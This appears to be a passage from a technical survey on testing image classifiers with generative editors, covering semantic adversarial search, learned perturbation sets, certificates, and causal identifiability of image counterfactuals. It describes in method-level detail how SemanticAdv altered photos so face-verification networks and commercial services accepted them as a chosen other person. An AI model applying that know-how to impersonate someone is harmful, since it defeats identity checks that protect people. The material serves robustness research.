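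The tester must also decide what to compare the edited image with. Dash and colleagues used the editor's reconstruction of the original, made from the same latent code with unchanged attributes, although the reconstructions were visibly imperfect copies. Comparing two generated images, as Denton and colleagues also did with faces, keeps inversion error out of the result but does not test the classifier on real photographs.

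### Searching for the worst edit

A worst-case test has the same form as the pixel attacks that Mądry and colleagues formalized, except that the search moves through the editor's inputs instead of through the pixels. If g(z, x) is the image that the editor makes from x with input z, Z is the set of inputs that the tester allows, and t is the correct class, the search tries to solve

maximize loss(f(g(z, x)), t) over all z in Z

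and the tester reports how often it finds a misclassified image, or the classifier's accuracy on the images it finds.

An early and influential example attacked face verification. A verification network turns each photograph into a vector and accepts two photographs as the same person if their vectors are close enough. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, tried to alter a photograph of one person so that the network would accept it as another, chosen person. They used StarGAN as the editor and proceeded as follows:

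1. They changed one attribute label, for example to add eyeglasses or pale skin.
2. They ran the photograph through the first half of StarGAN twice, with the old labels and with the new ones. Each run gives a feature map, a grid of numbers with many channels from which the second half of the network draws the image.
3. They mixed the two feature maps, F* = β ⊙ F_old + (1 − β) ⊙ F_new. Here β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the map, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
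4. They decoded F* into an image, measured how far its vector lay from that of the target person, and adjusted β to shrink the distance. They repeated this for up to 500 steps, with a penalty on weights that differ sharply between neighbouring positions.

The experiment covered 1,280 people, 17 attributes and four verification networks. When the networks were set to wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, attacks that changed a single attribute succeeded about 99% of the time or more, averaged over the attributes. At a stricter setting of one in 10,000, the average was between 77% and 96%, depending on the network. Attacks that tried all 17 attributes and kept the best result always succeeded at both settings, as did a standard pixel attack.

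The ordinary edits, without any search, almost never worked. Even with the best of 17 attributes, they fooled a network in at most 0.31% of cases. Replacing β with a single weight, which slides the whole image from "no glasses" to "glasses", did no better. So the success came from the thousands of separate weights and hardly at all from the glasses. A mixture that takes some channels from the version with glasses and others from the version without doesn't correspond to any amount of glasses, and it may not correspond to any real face. An average over plain edits would have made these networks look almost immune to this kind of error, while the search made them look defenceless. (Posing as one particular person is a demanding target, so the low figure doesn't establish that the networks would still recognize the person under the new glasses.)

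Qiu and colleagues also found that, at the stricter setting, edits to the whole face or to colour, such as pale skin, succeeded more often than edits to local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth. For some local shapes, the success rate fell below 50%. They inferred that the networks handle changes of shape better than changes of colour. But their experiment doesn't rule out that a change of skin colour succeeds more often because it affects much more of the image than an open mouth does.

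SemanticAdv did better than pixel attacks in other tests. The researchers altered photographs to fool their own network, then submitted them to two commercial verification services they had never queried. At the looser setting, Face++ accepted 67.7% of them, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack, and AliYun accepted 36.5%, compared with 30%. A network trained to resist pixel attacks was correct on 46.7% of images from a pixel attack but only 10% of those from SemanticAdv. SemanticAdv's images also looked somewhat more natural. In a study with 77 participants, people saw an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and picked the more reasonable-looking one. They picked the altered photograph 39% of the time for SemanticAdv and 30% for the pixel attack, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

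The same method misled a network that locates eyes and mouths, and one that labels the objects in street scenes. In one street example, the researchers inserted a car beside a pedestrian and searched for a version of the scene in which the network missed the pedestrian. Researchers still study attacks of this general kind. In 2026, for example, Shapira and colleagues experimented with slight changes of age and pose.

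### Learned perturbation sets

SemanticAdv limits the search only through the range of β and the smoothness penalty, and nobody knows exactly which images those limits allow. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed to learn the set of allowed images from examples. They define it as

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The decoder g takes the original image x and a code z, and S(x) contains every image g can make from x using a code with norm at most ε. These codes form a ball of radius ε in the space of codes, where a small change can add fog to the whole image. A pixel attack also searches a ball of radius ε, but one centered on the image itself.

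They learned g from pairs (x, x̃) of an original and a changed version of the same image. Designers of face editors rarely have such pairs, but software can add fog to a photograph, and a photographer can take the same scene under different lights, so the correct changed image is available in training. Their model is the conditional variational autoencoder from the previous section, conditioned on the original image instead of attribute labels. The encoder takes both images of a pair, and the decoder reconstructs x̃ from x and the code. Since the decoder already has x, the code only needs to record what changed.

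A learned set S(x) should have two properties. The necessary subset property holds for an image x and its real changed version x̃, with error at most δ, if some image x′ in S(x) lies within δ of x̃. This matters for worst-case tests, because a search of S(x) can't find a failure on fog if no image in the set resembles fog. The sufficient likelihood property holds if codes drawn at random give x̃ a high enough probability on average. This matters when the tester samples changes at random, either for an average-case test or to produce extra training images.

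Their Theorem 1 connects ordinary training to the necessary subset property. Suppose that for a given pair, codes drawn from the encoder rebuild x̃ with an average squared error of at most e, and that the KL term is at most K/2, so the encoder's codes stay close to the distribution p(z | x) that the model predicts from the original alone. Choose a share 1 − α, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds this share of a standard normal distribution. Then some code z exists with

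‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √K and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ e / (1 − α)

where z is measured from the centre of p(z | x) in units of its spread, and B is a constant that depends on the KL term. With α = 0.5, for instance, some image in a large enough set S(x) misses x̃ by at most twice the average error.

In the proof, at least one code within distance r of the encoder's average must have an error of at most e / (1 − α), because otherwise the average error would exceed e. The KL term then limits how far that code can lie from the centre of p(z | x), which gives the radius. Theorem 2 bounds the average error of randomly drawn codes, but its bound includes an extra factor that grows exponentially with the KL term.

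As e and K go to zero, the error in Theorem 1 vanishes and the radius shrinks to r. Wong and Kolter note that practical autoencoders may not reach this limit. Another obstacle is that an image can change in several ways. If K were zero, the code would hold no information about which change had happened, and the decoder could not rebuild both the foggy and the blurred version of one photograph. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, the KL term was between 22 and 69. The theorem explains why this kind of training is sensible, but whether S(x) contains real changes has to be measured.

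They measured it on three kinds of change. They rotated, rescaled and shifted handwritten digits at random. To CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, they applied 12 of the common corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich at the highest strength. For lighting, they used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. For each held-out pair, they searched S(x) for the image closest to x̃, and also drew random images from S(x). The errors below are mean squared differences per pixel.

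| Change | Error of the closest image found | Average error of random images |
|---|---|---|
| Moved and rotated digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Real lighting changes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The closest image is five to eight times better than a random one, so the sets contain something specific to each real change. The digits have the largest error, although their changes are the simplest to describe. This may be partly because a white stroke slightly out of place on black counts as a large difference. The model does not need many pairs for each image. With a single changed copy of each digit, it did about as well, with an error of 0.10.

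A tester can then run a standard attack that searches over the codes. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained classifier was 95.2% accurate on clean images and 67% accurate on the corruptions, but only 10.1% accurate when the attack could use codes up to length 10.2, a radius that covers about three quarters of the real corruptions. Training on the corruptions raised accuracy under this attack to 17.8%. Training against the attack raised it to 55.6%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 94.6%. The best classifier trained against pixel attacks reached 23.6% under the same attack on the codes.

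### What a certificate covers

An attack may fail only because it is weak, so its failure doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. A certificate is a proof that no code within some radius changes the prediction. Wong and Kolter obtained certificates with randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a vote. The procedure adds random noise of size σ to the code 10,000 times, decodes and classifies each result, and takes the most common class. If that class gets at least a fraction p of the votes, it remains the winner for every code within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 3.19 and p = 0.9, this distance is about 4.1. Because the procedure estimates p from a sample, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

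With that amount of noise, they certified correct predictions for 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3.9, and for none at radius 10.2. On the lighting data, where the task was to label each pixel with its material, they certified 12.4% of the pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes. That is low, but the same model labelled only 30.7% of the pixels correctly under ordinary changes of light.

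These proofs cover a real change only if S(x) contains it. On CIFAR-10, different corruptions need codes of different lengths, so a radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur and JPEG compression but excludes fog, frost and snow. A certificate at radius 3.9 therefore gives no guarantee about fog. Corruptions that were absent from the training pairs are not guaranteed to be in S(x) at any radius. With the noise level above, the voting classifier was 84.7% accurate on the 12 corruptions it was trained on and 65% accurate on three others.

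The certificate covers x′, the closest image in S(x), but not the real image x̃, even if the two differ only slightly. Extending it to x̃ would also require a proof that this small difference in pixels doesn't change the prediction.

S(x) can be too large as well as too small. Wong and Kolter chose a large ε because they considered leaving out real changes worse than including some extra images. The training objective doesn't ensure that the extra images are realistic, because the average error can be tiny even when the error at a few codes is huge. On the lighting data, searching the full radius began to produce images with dark shadows that hid the objects, and a classifier that fails on such an image may not be at fault.

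In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used VQGAN, a GAN with an encoder, to alter an image's code in up to 50 steps meant to raise the tested classifier's loss. After each step, three large pretrained models checked the image by voting on its class. If the majority no longer chose the original class, the search went back one step and stopped. The robustness score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images divided by its accuracy on the originals. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifiers ViT and Swin had almost the same accuracy on the original images, 82.4% and 81.7%. Their accuracy on the altered images was 39.6% and 54.9%, which gives scores of 48% and 67%.

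Each classifier is tested on images made specifically to fool it, so the two classifiers are scored on different images. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy on different generated sets can't settle which model is more robust. Dividing by ordinary accuracy doesn't fully solve this, since the search may have worked better against ViT. The vote also checks only that the class is preserved. The three models must still classify an edited dog as a dog, but its colour, its pose and the room behind it may all have changed, so a low score doesn't identify the attribute responsible.

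## Can the correct edit be learned from images and labels alone?

The correct edit generally can't be learned from images and labels alone. Two models of how photographs are produced can generate exactly the same images with the same labels, yet predict different results for how a particular photograph would have looked with glasses or at another age. More data of the same kind would not show which prediction is right, because both models already fit the data perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives it the same value, and most image counterfactuals are not identifiable.

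Pan and Bareinboim give an example with age and smiling. Suppose that half of the young people and half of the old people in a collection smile, and that smiling is not among the labels. In one model, age has no effect on whether a person smiles. In the other, changing a person's age between young and old would always reverse whether they smile. Both models produce 50% smiling faces at each age, so they cannot be told apart from photographs, however many there are. If a tester edits age to test a smile classifier that is always right, the flip rate is 0% under the first model and 100% under the second. The sensitivity is zero under both, because in the second model as many scores rise as fall.

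A better generative model doesn't help. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on systems that predict the consequences of actions, proves this for any generator that runs exactly in both directions. Let T₀ turn latent codes into faces without glasses and T₁ turn them into faces with glasses. As in a deep structural causal model, the edit that adds glasses is then

x̂ = T₁(T₀⁻¹(x))

If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, z and −z are equally likely. A second generator could therefore use −z in place of z when generating faces with glasses, and otherwise be identical to the first. It would produce the same distribution of faces and score the same on every measure of fit, but adding glasses to a face x would give T₁(−T₀⁻¹(x)), which may well be a different person's face.

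Extra training objectives can leave this freedom in place. In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) train an editor on its edited images as well as its reconstructions. They reward it when an edited image resembles real images with the target label, and when encoding the edited image gives back the original code. This discourages the editor from ignoring the label or discarding the person's identity. But the editor that reverses smiles could satisfy every objective, because its reconstructions are exact, its edited faces have the right distribution, and the encoder, which also receives the label, can learn to undo the reversal.

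A trained network is unlikely to reverse every smile, because its decoder uses mostly the same weights for both labels, which probably favours edits that leave most of the picture unchanged. But this tendency comes from the network's design and may not match the real process. The editor that slightly straightens the mouth whenever it adds glasses is a milder and more likely case of the same problem.

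### What a causal graph adds

To study which assumptions would help, Pan and Bareinboim describe the real process with an augmented structural causal model, which has two stages. An ordinary structural causal model first produces the labelled attributes V, such as age, gender and hair colour. A function then combines them with all the unlabelled circumstances U_I to produce the image:

I = f_I(V, U_I)

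They assume that anyone can read the labelled attributes off the finished image without error. This makes the editor's task easier than it is in practice, since real labels are often ambiguous or wrong.

They first show that images and labels alone almost never determine an image counterfactual. "Almost never" is meant in the mathematical sense that exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare among all possible models. One reason is that age and grey hair can be correlated even if age has no effect on hair. For instance, a photo agency might prefer grey-haired people when it chooses older people to photograph. An edit of age should then leave the hair alone, but if age itself turns hair grey, the edit should sometimes change it. The photographs could be identical in both cases.

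A causal graph specifies whether age directly affects hair, by including or omitting an arrow from one to the other. Pan and Bareinboim's second result is that the graph is still not enough to determine the correct edit. The smiling example is a case of this, since both of its models have the same arrows. Labelling more features would not solve the problem either, as their grey hair example shows.

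### The grey-hair example

Scaled up to 1,000 people, their invented dataset looks like this:

| | Grey hair | Other hair | Share grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | 144 | 216 | 40% |
| Old women | 96 | 144 | 40% |
| Young men | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| Young women | 48 | 192 | 20% |

(The paper's text codes young people as 0 and old people as 1, but its numbers and queries use the opposite coding. With the coding in the text, grey hair would be twice as common among the young. The table follows the numbers, which also match the description of a dataset with more older men and younger women.)

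In the causal graph, age affects hair colour, and the two have no hidden common cause. The young people therefore don't differ from the old in their tendency to go grey. Of 100 young people, 20 have grey hair, and 40 would have had it if they had all been old. The data don't determine which 40, because no pair of photographs shows the same person at both ages under the same circumstances.

If k of the 20 grey-haired young people would still have been grey when old, then 40 − k of the other 80 would have turned grey. Since k can be anything from 0 to 20, the share of these 80 who would turn grey lies between 0.25 (20/80) and 0.5 (40/80). These limits are known as Fréchet bounds. In terms of probabilities, the lower bound is 1 − 0.6/0.8 and the upper is 0.4/0.8.

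In Pan and Bareinboim's "true" model, a person's hair colour when young is independent of their hair colour when old, so k is 8 and the share is 32/80, or 0.4. They contrast it with a model in which age can only add grey hair, so k is 20 and the share is 0.25. The second model seems more realistic. In the first, 12 of the 20 grey-haired young people would lose their grey hair if they were older, which rarely happens without dye. The earlier calculation for the 50-year-old man made the same assumption.

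To find out what this range does to a robustness score, take an extreme classifier that gives a score of 1 to faces with grey hair and 0 to all others. A tester makes the 100 young people old and counts the changes:

| Assumption | Grey-haired people who stay grey | Others who turn grey | Sensitivity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age never removes grey hair | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 0.2 | 20% |
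| Hair colours at the two ages are independent | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 0.2 | 44% |
| Age removes grey hair from everyone who has it when young | 0 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.2 | 60% |

The measured flip rate can triple even when the classifier, the photographs and the causal graph stay the same, because it depends on which people have grey hair at each age as well as how many. The sensitivity doesn't change, because it depends only on how many people have grey hair at each age.

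The tester can easily lose this protection by selecting images by a feature that the edited attribute affects, because even the average then depends on what would have happened to particular people. If the tester uses only the 80 young people without grey hair, perhaps to get cleaner "before" pictures, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Settling for a value in the range

Since data and graph can't determine the true value, Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker goal. The tester first chooses a care set, the labelled features whose changes matter for the purpose. An editor is then a counterfactual-consistent estimator if it meets two conditions:

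1. It reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels exactly.
2. For every edit, the probabilities it gives to changes in the care set lie within the range that the data and the graph allow.

If the care set is age and gender, the range for gender is a single point. Age has no arrow to gender in the graph, so an edit of age must never change gender. If the care set also includes hair colour, a consistent editor may turn a young man's hair grey with any probability from 0.25 to 0.5 when it edits his age. An editor that changes only age never turns hair grey, so it is not consistent.

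Pan and Bareinboim prove that every model that fits the data exactly and obeys the graph is consistent. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the range consists of the values that such models can give. A designer can therefore build the graph into a network and train it in the usual way, without calculating the range first. Pan and Bareinboim tested this on images of coloured digits. Some had a bar across the top, and a larger digit made the bar less likely. When an edit turns a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit should stay red and the bar should vanish with a probability of at least 0.66. Their editor stayed within the range in all four training runs. Three rival editors fell outside it, including a conditional autoencoder that tended to change the colour and keep the bar.

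The guarantee is useful for a robustness test, but limited. An editor that reverses smiles is still consistent if smiling isn't labelled. If smiling is labelled and the graph has no arrow from glasses to smiling, any editor that straightens the mouth when it adds glasses violates the second condition. So a tester should, as far as possible, label every feature that the classifier might respond to and include it in the graph. A consistent editor also returns only one value from the range. Two consistent editors could give flip rates of 20% and 60% for the classifier in the table, and a tester who used only one of them wouldn't learn that the other result was possible.

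### Assumptions that single out one edit

Further assumptions can narrow the range to a single value. For grey hair, it's enough to assume that ageing never removes it, which gives 0.25. A similar assumption works for an attribute that is a single continuous number. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discusses the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain. This volume depends on age, brain volume and a noise term. Suppose that a higher noise value always gives a larger ventricle volume, whatever the person's age and brain volume. Then people keep their rank, so someone whose ventricles are larger than those of 70% of people of the same age and brain volume would, with a smaller brain, have ventricles larger than those of 70% of people of that age with the smaller brain volume. The data contain both distributions,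 so the answer is unique, provided that the causal graph is right and there are no hidden common causes.

Another option is to assume that the noise is added to the effect of the causes. *CAFE* (2026), a method for predicting counterfactuals, includes a proof that this assumption identifies individual counterfactuals when the causal graph is known. Under it, an unusually bright image would stay brighter than average by the same amount after the edit. The assumption rarely holds for pixels. For example, a spectacle frame replaces the skin behind it instead of adding a fixed amount to it, and the frame's shadow depends on the light.

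An image has no obvious rank order. One X-ray may be brighter than another at the top and darker at the bottom. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace rank with a condition that makes sense for many numbers at once. A map f from noise to images is monotone if, for any two noise vectors u₁ and u₂,

⟨f(u₁) − f(u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0

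where the brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Roughly, a step in the noise never moves the image in the opposite direction. Replacing z with −z breaks this condition.

Many monotone maps may still produce the same images, so they also require the map to be an optimal transport map. Of all the maps that turn the noise distribution into the image distribution, this one has the smallest average squared distance between each noise vector and its image. Brenier's theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one such map exists and it is monotone. "Dynamic" means that the noise moves to the image gradually, along a path that a network learns. The editor has one such map for each combination of attributes. It recovers the noise using the map for the old attributes and decodes it using the map for the new ones, so only one result is possible.

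De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also claim that the complete edit, from one image to the other, is monotone and so preserves rank. This is doubtful, because in several dimensions the composition of two monotone maps need not be monotone. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), (0, 9) both define monotone maps. Applied in that order, they turn the difference (5, −1) into (4, 27). The dot product of these two vectors is 20 − 27 = −7, and because it is negative, the composition is not monotone. The edit is unique even without this claim, because uniqueness follows from fixing the noise distribution and using the optimal transport map for each set of attributes.

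In a test with known answers, the model received one point on an ellipse and its angle, and had to draw the rest of the ellipse. An earlier model by other researchers had an average error of 607% when no hidden common cause was present. The optimal transport model's error was 0.76%. The same kind of network without optimal transport reached 2.3% when it took 50 small steps, so optimal transport accounts for little of the improvement over the earlier model. It made more difference with only two steps, reducing the error from 33.6% to 1.06%.

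The researchers then edited chest X-rays. As measured by an attribute predictor, their edits often matched the requested values much more accurately than those of the hierarchical autoencoder that two of them had helped develop in 2023. They warn that such scores are not evidence of identification. Relatedly, Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that if two editors both produce exactly the requested attribute values, any measure based only on those attributes gives them the same score, however much their images differ in other ways.

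### How plausible are these assumptions?

The main difficulty with the optimal transport result is that it identifies the edit only within a class of models, which may not include the real process. Cameras and ageing faces do not minimize squared distances between noise and pixels. The theory also requires the noise to have as many dimensions as the image and to correspond to it one to one. Dark sunglasses break this correspondence because they hide the eyes, yet an optimal transport editor that removed them would still return a single face.

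The proof also assumes that images with given attributes fill a convex region, so that a blend of any two possible images is also possible. Portraits don't fit this assumption, because blending two of them produces a double exposure. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding mild noise to the images to make their distribution smooth, but this wouldn't turn double exposures into ordinary photographs.

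Chest X-rays from two scanners may come closer to the assumptions. If one machine mainly produces higher contrast, brighter tissue stays brighter, and a monotone map could be a reasonable approximation. Finding the map is still hard, because the current method matches noise to images in batches and needs very large batches when images have many pixels. The condition also has to be part of training. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that no editing procedure can add it to a network already trained for ordinary image generation. When they used one such fixed network to enlarge the ventricles in brain scans, one editing procedure produced 82% of the requested change on average and another produced 47%.

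The absence of hidden confounding is a separate assumption, and its plausibility depends on how the images were collected. If a hospital sends each patient to whichever scanner is free, the choice of scanner probably has little to do with the patient's illness. But if the two scanners are in different hospitals, the patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The assumption is even less plausible for celebrity photographs, where nobody has labelled the occasion.

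De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend their result to some confounded cases where the researcher has measured suitable other variables. One such variable is an instrument, which influences the attribute but has no other connection to the image. The day's scanner schedule might be an example. *Flow IV* (2025) uses an instrument to edit the brightness of handwritten digits when brightness and digit are confounded. Its editor kept a 4 as a 4, while a model trained on the plain association turned it into other digits.

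Paired images would avoid most of these assumptions. A hospital could collect such pairs by scanning some volunteers on both machines, but a face dataset such as CelebA has none.

### Is a plausible edit enough?

A practical tester might reply that this matters little, because a robustness test needs only a realistic picture of the person with glasses, not the exact picture that would have existed. Much of the literature takes this approach. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) notes that medical imaging papers often call any change that keeps the sample's identity a counterfactual, and proposes calling such changes "image counterfactuals" to distinguish them from causal counterfactuals.

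The reply is right when the aim is to show that a classifier can fail. If an edited face is realistic and clearly smiling, and the classifier gives the wrong answer, it has failed on a picture it should handle, whether or not this person would really have looked like that. But this doesn't show that the glasses caused the failure, since the edit may have changed something else. And if the classifier passes, it has passed only on the versions the editor generated.

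It's also largely right for averages over a whole population. The sensitivity depends only on the distribution of the edited images, so an editor can pair faces wrongly and still give the correct value. Even the editor that reverses smiles gives the correct sensitivity, which is zero. But the distribution has to be right. If there is no hidden confounding, it can be calculated from real photographs, using the same weighting by occasion that gave 0.66 for the invented collection of portraits and snapshots.

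Dance, Orbanz and colleagues build a generator on this principle in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026). They start with photographs of women, among whom blond hair is over-represented, and alter them until hair colour has the same distribution as in the whole population. They state that the results are not counterfactuals of the individual photographs. Producing those would require assumptions that no data can test.

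Where this works, a tester can also estimate the average score from labelled real photographs, without an editor. The editor is then mainly useful for combinations with few real examples, which are also the ones for which it had the least training data.

A plausible edit is not enough to determine the flip rate, the average absolute change or anything about a particular patient, because these compare two scores for the same case. A tester can instead calculate and report the full range that the assumptions allow, such as 20% to 60% for the classifier that responds to grey hair. They can also narrow the question by specifying the frames, labelling the smile and requiring it to stay fixed, which leaves much less of the edit unspecified.

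## How does an error in the edit change the robustness score?

Even when only one edit is correct, a trained editor will miss it by some amount, and the classifier may react to the difference. For an image x with true counterfactual x* and edited image x̂, the tester measures f(x̂) − f(x) but wants f(x*) − f(x). Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over all images gives the bias of the sensitivity:

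bias = E[f(x̂) − f(x)] − E[f(x*) − f(x)] = E[f(x̂) − f(x*)]

An edit error biases the robustness score by the classifier's average reaction to that error, because the classifier's output on the original image cancels when the score is compared with the one a perfect edit would give. The bias therefore depends on the classifier as well as the editor. An editor that always blurs the background causes no bias for a smile classifier that uses only the mouth, but it may cause a large bias for one that also uses the background. Testing more images doesn't reduce the bias, because the editor makes the same error in the new ones.

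For the flip rate, call a flip false if the edited image changes the predicted class but the true counterfactual would not. Call it missed if the true counterfactual would change the class but the edited image does not. Then

measured flip rate − true flip rate = share of false flips − share of missed flips

False and missed flips can cancel. A measured flip rate of 8% may be exactly right even though every flip behind it is false.

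### Why a general bound is too loose

If the classifier's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two images, it is called Lipschitz with constant L. In that case

|bias| ≤ L · E‖x̂ − x*‖

This bound holds for any editor, but L has to cover the pair of images to which the classifier reacts most strongly, including adversarial pairs. Suppose a pixel attack can lower a score from 0.95 to 0.05 by changing every pixel by one step on a brightness scale of 255. Then L is at least 0.9 per step. If the edited images differ from the true counterfactuals by five steps per pixel, the bound is at least 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, but the bias cannot exceed 1 anyway because scores lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a bias below 0.05, the edited images would have to be within about 1/18 of a step per pixel of the true counterfactuals.

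The bound is loose because it treats every edit error as if it were the most harmful one of its size. For a small error, the change in score is approximately

f(x̂) − f(x*) ≈ ∇f(x*) · (x̂ − x*)

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel. A large error in the wallpaper may contribute almost nothing, while a tiny error that happens to resemble a pixel attack may change the class. The bound also gives no sign, so it can't show whether the classifier looks too robust or not robust enough. And a tester who doesn't have x* can't calculate the distance in the first place.

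### The null edit

One part of the bias can be measured without x*. In a null edit, the tester runs the image through the editor with its attribute value unchanged. With x₀ for the result, the measured effect splits into two parts:

f(x̂) − f(x) = [f(x̂) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − f(x)]

The second bracket is the classifier's reaction to reconstruction alone. It should be zero, because nobody asked for a change. The same split earlier separated inversion error from a step through a GAN's latent space, but it applies to any editor that can return an image with its old attributes. Substituting it into the bias gives

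bias = E{[f(x̂) − f(x₀)] − [f(x*) − f(x)]} + E[f(x₀) − f(x)]

Comparing x̂ with x₀ instead of x removes the last term. The rest of the bias remains, because the editor may still draw the glasses badly or move the mouth.

The measured effect can depend heavily on which images are compared. When Goyal and colleagues tested classifiers that relied on colour in images of coloured bars, comparing two generated images gave an estimate close to the true effect, while comparing an original with its edit gave about half the true effect or less. Reconstruction may not be the only reason for the gap, because they drew the latent codes at random for the first comparison and inferred them from the originals for the second. An inferred code can retain the old colour and weaken the edit.

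Subtracting the null edit works less well for class flips than for scores. Suppose a smile classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90, its blurred null edit 0.55, and the edited face with glasses 0.45. If glasses would also lower the sharp photograph's score by 0.10, the true counterfactual would score 0.80. The difference between the two generated images gives the correct sensitivity of −0.10. But with a threshold of 0.5, the class flips between them, and this flip is false because it happens only after blur has moved the score close to the threshold.

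An editor can reproduce the original perfectly in a null edit, where no attribute changes, and still be bad at changing attributes. The formula of Pawlowski and colleagues always returns an exact copy in a null edit, even if the model draws glasses badly. AttGAN is trained to return an exact copy too, so for both methods the null edit mainly tests how well the editor copies.

### Weak edits, leakage and artefacts

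The following table lists the usual effects of editor errors when the edited attribute should not affect the prediction, as with glasses and smiling.

| Error | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The edit is too weak | Hides failures |
| Another attribute changes too (leakage) | Adds false failures |
| The editor leaves artefacts | Adds false failures |
| The edit changes the correct label | Counts correct predictions as failures |
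| The editor produces only typical images | Misses rare failures |

If the editor leaves a share p of the images unchanged, and the classifier's failures are equally common among those images and the rest, the measured flip rate is (1 − p) times the true rate. Faint edits that change the score half as much as they should can hide more than half of the flips. Suppose real glasses lower every score by 0.2, faint ones lower it by 0.1, and no original score lies between 0.5 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, real glasses flip the prediction for every face that originally scores between 0.6 and 0.7, while faint ones flip none.

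Weak edits are a known problem with diffusion models. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain that simply giving the model the new attribute values may not change the image enough. Designers therefore often add guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the list of attributes c and once without it (written ∅), and the editor exaggerates the difference:

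ε = ε(∅) + ω · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

A guidance weight ω above 1 strengthens the edit. But the condition c normally lists every labelled attribute, including those that should stay the same, so guidance exaggerates those too. In Xia and colleagues' examples, strong guidance towards a female face also strengthened the smile, and strong guidance towards a smile made a person look older and added glasses. They also edited patients' sex in chest X-rays and measured how well an attribute predictor recognized the attributes that should have stayed the same. The predictor's AUC, which measures how well its scores separate images with an attribute from images without it, rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance, but by only 0.6 points with separate weights for the attributes to be changed and those to be kept.

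Exaggerating an existing attribute can make a classifier look more robust than it is. If a tester edits the gender of slightly smiling faces and guidance also broadens their smiles, the smiles become easier to detect. A smile classifier may then label the edited faces correctly even though it would fail on the true counterfactuals, where the smiles stay slight.

More often, leakage replaces one attribute value with another. The make-up edits of Denton and colleagues often changed the hair and sometimes added or removed beards. A smile classifier that responds to beards but not to make-up would then seem to respond to make-up. Leakage can also cancel a real effect. If glasses raise the score by 0.1 and the leaked change to the mouth lowers it by 0.1, the measured sensitivity is zero.

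Artefacts have a similar effect, except that the classifier reacts to something no real image would contain. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that an existing diffusion method that edits only inside a marked region of a chest X-ray could leave sharp breaks at the region's border. A classifier never trained on such breaks may well make mistakes on them. An editor that smooths an image might instead reduce mistakes by removing noise that had confused the classifier.

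### When the editor and the classifier learn the same shortcut

*RadEdit* also describes a kind of leakage that hides a serious failure. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. The two therefore tend to appear together in hospital archives, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. Exposing this requires an X-ray with the pneumothorax removed and the drain still in place. A classifier that relies on the drain will still predict a pneumothorax.

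An editing model that has learned the same association may remove the drain along with the pneumothorax. The classifier then predicts a healthy lung, and the test counts this as correct. Pérez-García and colleagues saw this kind of error when they used a diffusion model to remove diseases without specifying which parts of the image to keep. The model had learned the association even though they had trained it on several collections of X-rays.

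Here the prediction should change, because the edit removes the disease the classifier is meant to detect. Removing the drain too makes the expected answer more likely, so the leak hides a failure. In the glasses test, the prediction should stay the same, so a leak that the classifier responds to will usually add a failure.

An editor trained on the classifier's data is especially likely to unintentionally change a feature that the classifier uses. Training encourages the classifier to use any feature that predicts the label, and encourages the editor to produce images typical of the requested attribute. If 90% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also contain a drain, detecting drains helps the classifier predict pneumothorax, and drawing them helps the editor produce typical pneumothorax images. The editor's errors therefore tend to affect parts of the image that the classifier responds to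 strongly. An editor trained on other data would also make mistakes, but the classifier might ignore more of them.

Goyal and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the classifier's training data. An advantage of this is that the autoencoder produces the kind of images the classifier was built for.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that generators reproduce such associations. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit had a correlation of 0.95, and made digits 0 to 4 always thin and 5 to 9 always thick. They then trained generators on these images, added the generated images to a classifier's training data, and tested the classifier on digits without these correlations. If a generator had separated colour and thickness from the digit, its images should have helped the classifier on this test.

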